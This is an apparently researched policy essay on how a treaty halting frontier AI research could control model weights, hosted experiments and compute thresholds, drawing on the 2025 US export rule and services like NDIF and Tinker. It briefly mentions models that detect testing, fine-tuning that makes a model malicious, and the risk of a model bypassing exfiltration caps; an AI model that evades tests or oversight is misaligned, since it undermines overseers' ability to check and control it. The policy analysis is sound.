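The rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the weights were public. A company needed a licence to send such weights to another country or to pass them from one user to another abroad. BIS would normally refuse a licence, but made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside China and other countries under an American arms embargo if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

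BIS wanted to control weights because anyone who has them can copy them, run the model without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards more easily. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's abilities permanently. The agency set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers offered similar ones.

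The count included pretraining and all later training, so it combined inherited and new compute. A technical note derives the formula 6 × N × D. Under this rule, the closed checkpoint trained with 9.99 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed a licence after another 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning.

BIS also counted teacher models more strictly than the European Commission does. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the teacher's training as well. This would close the unreleased-teacher loophole that worried Pistillo and Villalobos, while exempting someone who fine-tunes on a few hundred answers. For s1, training on Gemini's traces made up far less than 10 per cent of the total, so Gemini's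 own training would not have counted.

### A threshold that rose with the best open model

The agency saw little point in guarding a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download. It therefore let the threshold rise as public models improved. Let T be the number of operations needed, with the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best public one. Then

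Threshold = the larger of 10^26 and T.

If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, companies could export any closed model trained with fewer operations. This threshold would not fall when researchers found more efficient methods, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted companies to be able to rely on the exemption. Officials would compare the models on widely used benchmarks, and an exporter could rely on their published guidance or ask for a ruling.

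This awkwardly mixes capability and compute, since officials would measure the capability of the public model but only the training compute of the closed one. A company with good unpublished algorithms might use fewer than T operations to train a model well ahead of every public one, and then export it freely. BIS acknowledged that closed models owed part of their lead to such algorithms.

### Models derived from open ones

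A fine-tuned version of a public model was not normally controlled, even if its new weights stayed private. The exemption ended only when the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of T, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanatory notes give 2 × 10^25 instead, but the figure in the legal text is exactly a quarter of 10^26.) Even then, the model was controlled only if its total training operations reached the main threshold. The table shows how much training someone could add before needing a licence, assuming T was no more than 10^26.

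| Operations already used to train the starting model | Allowance if its weights are public | Allowance if its weights are closed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 (as for DeepSeek-V3) | 9.7 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 6.2 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 9.99 × 10^25 (hypothetical) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^23 |

Publishing the weights made no difference for the first two models, because training either of them up to 10^26 operations would already have used more than the exemption allowed. But a developer could have trained the third 250 times as much if its weights were public. BIS explained that people may need to fine-tune open models for beneficial uses. The smallest allowance for a public model was also 250 times the draft treaty's limit on post-training, so the rule would not have affected any of the experiments on open models in earlier sections.

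### Withdrawal and the present position

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. It also stopped enforcing the rule. However, Commerce later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the text would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a formal rulemaking. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the GAO declared that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until the government submitted it to Congress. The GAO cannot make BIS enforce the export rule, so the decision had little practical effect.

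The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on access to chips. It removed both the 4E091 classification and the provision for weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it a major change because BIS had previously advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing power as a service.

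Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. By BIS's measure of performance, the limit equals about 760 H100 chips. That many chips could repeat the s1 training run in about half a minute, so the rule does little to prevent small experiments on a downloaded model.

The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that on 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before the company could make its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but in July Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. The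 letter restricted the use of closed models through their developer's servers, which the 2025 rule had deliberately allowed.

### What a treaty could borrow

A control on who may possess a model's weights covers experiments on them however little compute they use. Someone barred from having the weights cannot run a probe on the model, remove a direction from its activations or fine-tune it on a thousand examples. The draft treaty's FLOP limits would not cover any of these experiments. A possession control also does not require an inspector to decide whether an experiment would "materially advance" the field, whereas Article VIII of the draft does.

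The necessary records are also easier to obtain, because the original developer can calculate the model's total training compute once, before anyone else receives a copy. Fine-tuning the model or storing its weights at lower precision does not reduce that total, so a modified copy of a controlled model stays controlled.

However, an export rule restricts possession only indirectly, by restricting transfers. Two American laboratories could have exchanged weights without a licence. Anthropic could have carried out the introspection and workspace studies on Claude as it did, because it already had the weights. Foreign employees of American companies did not need a licence to work with weights either. The companies most likely to find better training methods would therefore have been free to look for them. A treaty that aimed to slow this research would have to license developers and set conditions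 on how they used their own models.

Such conditions would require some of the judgement that a possession rule avoids. If an agency let a company run its model for customers and test its safety, but forbade it to try new training methods, the agency would need to tell one kind of experiment from another. It would at least have only a few organisations to supervise at first, although Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that the number would grow without a halt.

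The moving threshold would suit a treaty less well. BIS wanted to keep foreign rivals from getting ahead of what was public, so it made sense to stop controlling a closed model once the public had something better. In a treaty meant to hold capability down, the same clause would be counterproductive, because each time somebody improved a public model through permitted post-training, T could rise and more closed models could leave control. A fixed list of models, or a fixed reference model like the one in OpenAI's monitoring policy, would avoid this.

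### Weights that are already public

The main limit of any control on weights is that nobody can recall a published model, as Scher and colleagues accept. National Law Review reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion, and that about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. Many of those downloads must be repeats, but even if only one in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would be a million copies.

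A government could still make it illegal to host or use a listed model. Large companies, universities and Hugging Face would probably obey, so the law would make experiments on public models less common and harder to publish. It would not stop a small group that already had a copy and sixteen chips. The possession rule is therefore reliable only for models whose weights are still closed or that developers have yet to train.

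How much the rule leaves uncontrolled depends on how far public models trail closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about four to eight months. In May, Epoch AI put the gap at about four months. According to National Law Review, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, judged in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July the center rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as comparable overall to an American model about six months older, and called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release in June. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July and came ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, though one leaderboard is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

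BIS set some of its chip export limits to keep foreign data centres about twelve months behind the clusters used to train the most advanced models. With downloadable models only four to eight months behind the most advanced ones, a group without a licence can download a better model than this policy would have let it train.

Normally, a control on closed weights delays public access to similar abilities by only a few months. Under a halt, the delay could be much longer, because nobody could lawfully pretrain a stronger open model. Public models would improve only through post-training, better prompting and agent software.

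### Whether to restrict future releases

The 2025 rule exempted published weights, so a company needed a licence to send its weights to a university in Brazil but not to publish them for anyone to download. BIS defended the exemption by arguing that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". It noted that no known open model had reached 10^26 operations and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also promised to keep monitoring the risks. If a treaty included the same exemption, any developer could avoid the control by publishing its weights.

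The case for restricting releases rests on the reasons BIS gave for controlling closed weights, since publishing a model's weights makes it even easier to copy the model and remove its safeguards. Chan and colleagues add that cheap fine-tuning lets many more people adapt a powerful model to a harmful purpose. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model would also make the test for release strict, because a developer would have to show what its model could do both before and after fine-tuning. The results from s1 and the insecure-code experiment suggest that it would be hard to show what a model could do after fine-tuning.

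On the other side, BIS argued that open weights let small research groups study model safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. They also let governments and independent researchers assess the risks, and they help small companies with specialist knowledge that large developers lack, such as makers of translation software. BIS observed that closed weights can be used only by the developer, those who negotiate with it and anyone who steals them. Despite their worries, Chan and colleagues agree that open weights are valuable to independent research.

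The experiments in this field support them, since outsiders tested both the workspace and the introspection findings on open models. If all strong models had been closed, outsiders would have needed the company's permission to check its claims.

Another objection is dependence on a few suppliers. At a summit in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" on American AI overnight. A business that has downloaded a model can keep using it after access is cut off.

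The case for restricting releases is stronger during a halt than in ordinary times. Researchers would keep the open models they already have, which are only months behind the closed ones, and new pretraining would no longer widen that gap. A government could correct a mistaken delay later, but it could not reverse a release that turned out to be dangerous. But the strongest open models now come from China, so an American ban would not have stopped them. The draft treaty has an advantage over such a ban because China would be one of the two governments leading its coalition.

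### Keeping closed weights closed

Theft can defeat a rule on who may possess model weights as completely as publication can. At 8 bits per weight, a closed model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be a 671 GB file, which fits on one ordinary disk. Someone could copy it in under four minutes over a connection of 25 gigabits per second. BIS saw some risk of theft even when a trusted company held the weights in an allied country, and thought the risk might be greatest for the newest models.

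One useful defence is to cap all outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights, since the weights are much larger than the text a model writes. If a million people each receive a thousand tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the text comes to 4 GB a day. A cap of ten times that amount would force a thief to spend about seventeen days extracting the weights, which gives security staff time to notice. OpenAI's September incident is a reason to ensure that neither the model nor outsiders can bypass the cap.

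A cap on traffic does not stop an employee who can walk out with a disk, so the developer also has to limit the number of copies and of people who can reach them. This conflicts with giving researchers their own copies. Suppose that fifty laboratories each had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one theft that year would be

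1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent.

With a single holder it would be 2 per cent. So a licensing authority that wanted outside research on closed models would have good reason to let researchers work on the developer's servers instead of receiving the weights.

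## Research on models whose weights stay with a host

Researchers can experiment on a model without having its weights if the organisation that holds them runs the experiments on its own servers. Ordinary commercial access is too limited for this, because customers send and receive text but cannot see the model's activations. Two existing services allow much more. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers read and change the activations of hosted models. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Tinker, a commercial service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both services mainly serve open models, so neither had to be built to guard secret weights, but a government could require similar arrangements for closed models.

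### Running code inside a hosted model

Much research on the internals of language models uses weak models. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues examined 184 papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Stronger open models were available, but loading one with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of chip memory, and the researcher has to write software to split it across many machines. NDIF loads each large model once and shares it among many users.

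A researcher writes her experiment in Python using NNsight, a free package. The code names a hosted model, gives it a prompt and specifies which activations to read or change. NNsight converts these instructions into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where each one connects to the model's calculations. The only restriction on the graph's structure is that it cannot contain a loop, so a change to one layer can depend on anything the model has already computed, but not on a result that the change itself affects.

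NDIF's servers receive the graph, insert its operations into the model's forward pass and return only the values that the researcher marked for saving. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher sends the prompt "The truth is the" to a small Llama 3.1 model, with an instruction to set three activations in a middle layer to 10. The servers return the model's scores for the next word, in which a word like "lie" now ranks above "truth". The system can also calculate gradients, edit weights and run short training loops.

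The amount of data that leaves the server depends on how the researcher designs the experiment. Suppose she trains a probe on 10,000 prompts, using a model with DeepSeek-V3's 7,168 activations per token. Saving the activations at every token of thousand-token prompts would produce 143 GB, while saving only those at the last token would produce 143 MB. If she trains the probe on the server, she needs to download only 7,169 numbers, or less than 30 KB. A host that wanted to protect a closed model could therefore set a low limit on returned data and still allow this kind of study.

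NDIF is free for researchers. In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older language model GPT-J and an image generator, and offered to load other models, including checkpoints, on request. NDIF's *NNsight* also mentions smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models.

### Directing training on someone else's chips

Tinker divides training between the customer's computer and the host's. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, the customer's program runs on an ordinary laptop and uses four kinds of command. One sends examples to the model and calculates how the weights should change, another applies the change, a third generates text with the model, and the last saves or reloads the result. For reinforcement learning, the program requests a batch of answers, scores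 them, sends them back with their scores, and repeats. None of these commands returns activations, so Tinker suits experiments like s1 and R1-Zero but not probing.

Customers train only adapters. For each weight matrix W that the adapter modifies, the host leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Thinking Machines Lab gives the formula for combining them afterwards:

W_merged = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

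Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling number. If W had 7,168 rows and columns and r were 32, the adapter for W would contain about 459,000 numbers, compared with 51 million in W itself.

The table uses autumn 2026 prices from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, before the retirements planned for 23 October. It includes the cost of the experiment with a thousand examples (five million tokens) and the cost of training up to 10^22 FLOP, counting four operations per active parameter per token.

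| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training price per million tokens | Thousand-example experiment | Training with 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $160 | $770,000 |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | 975 billion | 41 billion | $5.61 | $28 | $340,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | $4.98 | $25 | $780,000 |
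| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.74 | $4 | $370,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $21 | $380,000 |

Reinforcement learning costs more because customers also pay for the text the model generates. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, generating a million tokens and training on them costs $8.58. A run the size of Phi-4-reasoning's, with 460 million tokens, would cost about $4,000. A run with as many tokens as R1-Zero's would cost between $180,000 and $370,000, depending on average answer length.

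Thinking Machines Lab lets customers download the adapters they train on open models. Its *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export an adapter for use elsewhere, and its *tinker checkpoint* describes a command that uploads one to Hugging Face. The company's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) gives customers no right to download the weights of its own models without its written agreement, although a policy the company issued in July 2026 covers weights it chooses to release.

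### What a host could enforce

A host already has most of the information it would need to measure compute. It counts tokens in order to send bills, and it knows each model's active parameters, so it could estimate an account's FLOP as

FLOP ≈ N × (4 × tokens trained on + 2 × tokens read or written)

where N is the number of active parameters. Adding up an account's runs would take no extra work, whereas the draft treaty has no rule for combining successive runs on one checkpoint. The formula also counts text that a model writes for later training, and a host like NDIF could count the forward passes in a probing study. The treaty's definition of a training run leaves out both. If researchers used several hosts, an agency would have to collect the totals from all of them under verified names.

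At Tinker's prices, few academic groups could afford to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A host could enforce a much lower limit than inspectors could elsewhere, such as 10^20 FLOP a month for each project. Using all of it on Inkling would cost about $3,400. The s1 training run would use at most a tenth of this allowance, so even this limit would not stop experiments that greatly change a model with very little compute.

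Logs would be more useful than meters for small experiments. An NDIF graph records exactly what the researcher did to the model, so an inspector could rerun it and compare the results. A host like Tinker could keep the training examples, the settings and the order of the steps. Thinking Machines Lab, which runs Tinker, reserves the right to monitor customers' activity and content by automated or manual review, and to suspend accounts. It doesn't promise to check every run, but a licensing authority could make that a condition of hosting a controlled model.

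A host could also refuse to release trained weights. For an open model, this would keep the modified version where the host can monitor its use, though the researcher could train the same model elsewhere if she had the chips. For a closed model, an adapter is of little use without the original weights, which reduces the risk of releasing it. But the host would need a specific rule for adapters, because a traffic cap designed to stop someone from copying a 671 GB model would not block such small files. An example in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation shows checkpoint files of 88 to 306 MB.

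Keeping adapters on the host limits research. NDIF and Tinker both list gpt-oss-20B, so a researcher could use Tinker to train an adapter on insecure code, then ask NDIF to load it so she could look for the change in the model's activations. If neither host let weights out, she could do both parts of the study only if one host offered both training and access to activations.

### Judging what an experiment is for

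Hosts can see what a customer runs much more easily than why they run it. The fine-tuning that made Haiku 4.5 more honest could have the same settings and FLOP as a run meant to improve long-term planning. A reviewer who read the training examples would see which set was about honesty and which was about planning, but planning data might also belong to a study of how models deceive their overseers.

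In reinforcement learning, the host may see even less. If the customer's program calculates the scores on the customer's own computer, the host receives each answer and its score but not the scoring rule. The host could require customers to submit the scoring program too. A reviewer could then see which behaviour the run rewards, but not whether the underlying method would also improve models in general.

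*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends that high-risk organisations register research plans in advance and that AI systems screen their code. Scher concedes that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to, and expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. Registration would also make the violation clear if someone registered one plan and carried out another.

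Automated screening can also flag mostly permitted runs when few runs break the rules. Suppose a host screens 10,000 runs a month, ten of which break the rules, and the screening flags 90 per cent of forbidden runs and 2 per cent of permitted ones. It would flag nine forbidden runs and about 200 permitted ones, so more than 95 per cent of the flagged runs would be permitted. Human reviewers could handle about 209 cases a month, but only if the host gave them enough context to decide and gave researchers a quick way to appeal.

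Choosing which research to support is easier than deciding which to forbid. Thinking Machines Lab has a grant programme for safety research, and NDIF could give safety projects priority when its chips are busy. An applicant wrongly turned down would miss out on a grant or wait longer for access, whereas a wrong rejection under a treaty could make the experiment illegal.

### What outside researchers need and lose

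Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say outsiders face two obstacles: companies keep the best models' weights secret, and most universities cannot afford the hardware for large open models. They cite Casper and colleagues (2024) on what outsiders need, and Bucknall and Trager (2023), who called for structured access that lets researchers see more of a model than commercial services do. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NDIF as a compromise between closed models, which concentrate power and knowledge in a few companies, and open models, whose damaging effects nobody is accountable for. Researchers get detailed access "without taking custody of the underlying model".

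With this kind of access to Claude, outsiders could have used the original models instead of open ones to check Anthropic's introspection and workspace studies.

Researchers without a copy of the weights would still depend on the host, for example to keep a model running. Thinking Machines Lab retired nineteen models on 12 June 2026, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and marked DeepSeek-V3.1 for retirement on 23 October. A researcher can find a retired open model elsewhere, but once the only host of a closed model withdraws it, nobody outside the host can check the published results. A licence could require hosts to keep any model that appears in published research available for, say, five years.

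A host's terms can also discourage criticism. Thinking Machines Lab forbids customers from using its service for "benchmarking or competitive analysis" of the service, or "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage". It can end the agreement at any time for any reason. These terms are for commercial customers, and the company may never apply them to academic work, but similar terms would make it harder for a researcher to report a serious flaw in the host's own model.

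A host can also read a study's unpublished data and work out what the study is looking for. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on customers' content or share it with anyone who would use it to develop technology. That promise protects a business's data reasonably well, but it would be less reassuring to an auditor who must keep test questions secret from the model's developer, especially if the developer could change the model's behaviour before the audit ended.

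An independent host would avoid much of this conflict. A public body like NDIF could hold a closed model's weights, show the developer only summary records and decide for itself who gets access. The extra copy would add some risk of theft. If the developer and the host each had a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if fifty laboratories held their own copies. Researchers would have to trust that the host was running the genuine model, but inspectors could confirm this by comparing the two copies.

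### Finding small experiments elsewhere

A host can supervise only the people who use it. Anyone with an open model and a few chips can work without one. Scher calls groups of fewer than eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that would reliably find them all. About half of the pretraining innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed no more computing capacity than that. An agency would have to learn of such work from people, documents or the resulting models.

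In Article IX of their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The treaty's agency could track where these researchers work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI developers. Each country would set its own penalties and stay in contact with researchers whose work comes close to being restricted.

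Most of this has precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the sites they visit. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, which suggests that an agency could interview researchers and also offer them jobs.

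Interviews are practical only if few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If each researcher needed an interview every three months and an inspector could hold 200 a year, interviewing the company staff would take 100 inspectors and interviewing the conference attendees would take 1,400. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less skill than designing a frontier training run. Hugging Face had eight million users in April 2025, and interviewing all of them every three months would take 160,000 inspectors. Discovering a widely useful training method is harder than using one, so interviews with the best few thousand researchers would still reach many of the people most likely to make such a discovery.

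Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each participant independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of exposure would be 99 per cent for a project with 100 people but about 10 per cent for one with two. Scher still ranks whistleblowers among the best ways of finding secret projects, partly because reporting channels cost little and intrude on few people. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

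The treaty would allow a challenge inspection after a tip, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the council that approves inspections would have to agree unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. No country would have to accept more than twenty inspections a year. That might be enough for suspected data centres, but hardly enough for suspected fine-tuning. The s1 run took 26 minutes, so inspectors would be looking for records of an experiment that had already finished. Scher points out that researchers usually keep notes and results because they need them, and he proposes international search warrants for files and computers.

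Another approach is to look for the results of forbidden research. Inspectors could review declared training runs for unfamiliar algorithms, since a group that secretly discovered one would want large, monitored clusters to make full use of it. They could also test new models for improvements that their declared training does not explain. Scher admits that such tests can only justify further investigation, because nobody can predict a model's abilities well from its training and some models can tell when they are being tested. Both checks work better for pretraining methods than for post-training methods. Someone who improves an existing model with a small run may never need a monitored cluster, and inspectors cannot test a model that its owner keeps private.

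Scher expects the law itself to deter most researchers and companies, because the research would be a crime and funding would dry up. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might keep foreign inspectors out of classified programmes even if those programmes were doing nothing wrong.

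The stronger measures could also do harm. Scher's list of 28 mechanisms includes software that monitors employees' computers, sting operations and polygraphs, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is greater when policing small experiments than when policing large training runs, because an agency trying to find every small experiment would have to watch far more people.

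AI systems that can do research by themselves would make interviews and employment records much less useful. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, and Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He thinks inspectors would have one advantage, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Hosts could check what their models are working on, as many companies already do for other prohibited uses, but Scher thinks it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the checks covered everything.

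## The candidate rules applied to the same experiments

A host that logs a small experiment, or an inspector who finds one, still needs a rule to judge it by. The table applies five candidate rules to five experiments. Four start from an existing model. The fifth trains a new billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens, which takes 10^21 FLOP.

The rule that counts only new compute uses the draft treaty's thresholds. It requires monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The combined rule adds inherited compute to new compute and bans any total above 10^24 FLOP. The fractional rule limits new compute to 1 per cent of inherited compute. The size cap forbids work on models with more than 10 billion parameters, including the 32-billion-parameter models used for s1 and for the open-weight version of the insecure-code experiment. The last rule requires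 a licence to hold the weights of any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, even if the weights are public.

| Experiment | New compute only | New plus inherited compute | New compute at most 1% of inherited | Size cap | Licence for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (new 4.5 × 10^18, inherited 3.5 × 10^24) | Allow: far below 10^22 | Ban: total above 10^24 | Allow: limit is 3.5 × 10^22 | Ban: 32 billion parameters | Licence needed, but anyone can download the weights |
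| Emergent misalignment (new 4 × 10^17, inherited about 3.5 × 10^24) | Allow: far below 10^22 | Ban: total above 10^24 | Allow: limit is about 3.5 × 10^22 | Ban: 32 billion parameters | Licence needed, but anyone can download the weights |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (new 6 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^23, inherited 3.3 × 10^24) | Allow, monitor or ban, depending on the estimate | Ban: total above 10^24 | Allow or ban, depending on the estimate: limit is 3.3 × 10^22 | Ban: 671 billion parameters | Depends on the conditions of DeepSeek's licence |
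| Probing a closed frontier model (new 7.4 × 10^17, inherited above 10^24) | Allow: no training of the model | Ban: inherited compute alone is above 10^24 | Allow: limit is above 10^22 | Ban: almost certainly above 10 billion parameters | Allow through a licensed host |
| New small model (new 10^21, inherited none) | Allow: a tenth of 10^22 | Allow: total is 10^21 | No answer: nothing inherited | Allow: 1 billion parameters | Allow: trained with too little compute |

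The inherited figure for emergent misalignment assumes that the model had as much pretraining as Qwen2.5. The combined rule and the size cap are applied here to every experiment, but they would allow the probing study if they applied only to training.

### What each rule catches

s1 and the insecure-code experiment get the same verdict in every column, although one made a model much better at mathematics and the other showed how fine-tuning can make a model malicious. None of these rules depends on what an experiment is for. No rule bans the new small model, which used over 200 times as much new compute as s1 and would be much less capable.

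A rule that counts only new compute would miss everything in the table except perhaps R1-Zero, and lowering the threshold would not help much. To catch s1, the limit would have to be about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would reach in under three hours. That limit would also catch the harmless small model and still miss the insecure-code run.

One defence of the rule is that most discoveries matter only if they work at a large scale. Scher cites engineers who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but scale poorly. Researchers therefore need larger runs to find out which ideas work, and larger runs are easier to detect. This is a good argument about pretraining methods, but Muennighoff and colleagues tested the s1 recipe directly on the model they wanted to improve, so they didn't need a larger run.

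A second defence is that low-compute improvements have limits. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, thought it unlikely that better post-training would let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They suggest that regulators leave a safety buffer for future improvements. For example, if post-training could improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a regulator worried about models trained with 10^25 FLOP would limit pretraining to 10^24. But a buffer protects only against models that nobody has trained yet.

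A rule that adds inherited compute has the opposite problem, because it bans all further training of any checkpoint already above the ceiling, even a single step on one sentence. It bans the s1 run, which raised its model's total from 3.5 × 10^24 to 3.5000045 × 10^24 FLOP, just as it would ban repeating the whole pretraining, which would have raised the total to 7 × 10^24.

It would also ban repairs. Researchers at OpenAI reversed emergent misalignment by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples, but under this rule a company that found such a flaw in a large model could only withdraw it or filter its answers. Supporters of a halt might accept this because a complete ban leaves no allowance for developers to exploit, and an agency could license particular repairs. Its officials would then have to decide which runs were harmless without relying on the FLOP count.

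A fractional limit allows more new compute on models that had more training. At 1 per cent, the allowance is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The last figure equals the draft treaty's limit for training an entire new model. If the aim is to limit capability, the strongest checkpoints should not get the largest allowances.

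The argument for limiting new training to a fraction of inherited compute is that the fraction measures how much a modification changes a model. The EU therefore has reason to use it to decide who is responsible for a modified model. But the fraction measures this well only if the new training resembles the old, and s1's training did not. A fractional limit would have to be about a millionth of inherited compute to ban s1, while the EU's one-third threshold would allow even R1-Zero.

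The size cap and the weight licence restrict the low-compute experiments because both rules depend on the model and not on the run. They restrict safety research for the same reason. Under the cap, researchers could still study emergent misalignment in small models, but the effect is often much weaker there. A drafter could reduce the harm to safety research by capping only the size of models people train and letting them run larger ones. This would allow probing but still block the fine-tuning experiments.

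A weight licence can allow both if researchers work through a licensed host. Its main weakness is that public checkpoints, such as those behind s1, cannot be recalled. Supporters can reply that the licence would still cover the stronger models that companies have not released, which matter more to a halt. Much would also depend on the licence's conditions. DeepSeek would presumably have held a licence for its own base model, so only a condition on further training could have stopped R1-Zero.

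Any fixed FLOP limit also becomes more permissive as methods improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match a level somebody has already reached falls sixtyfold each year. Some developers probably catch up by learning from stronger models, so the rate might fall during a halt. An agency could keep lowering its thresholds, as the draft treaty permits, but only until they became too low to enforce.

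### Stricter limits for stronger models, and licences by purpose

A drafter could count only new compute but lower the limit as inherited compute rises. One such rule would be:

Limit on new compute = 10^46 ÷ inherited compute

The rule would allow 10^22 FLOP of further training for a checkpoint trained with 10^24 FLOP, and 10^21 for one trained with 10^25. DeepSeek-V3 would get about 3 × 10^21, half the lowest estimate for the R1-Zero run, so the rule would ban that run whichever estimate is right. It would still allow s1 and the insecure-code experiment.

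The constant would have to fall from 10^46 to about 10^43 to ban s1. DeepSeek-V3's allowance would then be 3 × 10^18 FLOP, enough to train on about 14 million tokens. This would block a lot of harmless commercial fine-tuning but still allow the insecure-code run. A sliding limit is therefore useful against medium-sized runs but doesn't stop very small ones.

The formula also relies on inherited compute, a poor proxy for a checkpoint's strength. A developer with efficient methods could train a strong model with little compute and then get a large allowance for improving it. An agency could instead base the limit on the checkpoint's test scores.

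Another possibility is to license experiments for named purposes. The blogger Beren argues that a pause should cover only AI that helps to build better AI, along with related work such as chip design, and should not restrict AI for biology, mathematics and other sciences. He guesses that devoting a frontier model's entire compute and data budget to biology could make the model 10 to 100 times better at that subject, and he thinks such a model would be very unlikely to become able to improve AI. Companies would also have less reason to break the rules if they could still earn money from specialised models.

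Beren admits that this would be much harder to enforce than a limit on compute, because inspectors would have to keep checking which data and practice tasks went into each large run. Developers could also get the forbidden tasks included by arguing that practice in AI research helps a model with biology.

The s1 run shows how easily someone could relabel a project. Muennighoff and colleagues were looking for a simple way to train reasoning models, which is AI research. But a company could have submitted the same thousand examples as a mathematics project, and the model would also have improved at doctoral-level science questions.

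Purpose licences are more reliable when an inspector can check the purpose from the experiment, as with a probing study that leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning to remove a known flaw also qualifies, because the agency can test whether the flaw is gone and whether anything else has improved. A single licence could cover a whole class of such work, so the agency would not have to review tens of thousands of fine-tuned models one at a time.

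### Counting by effect

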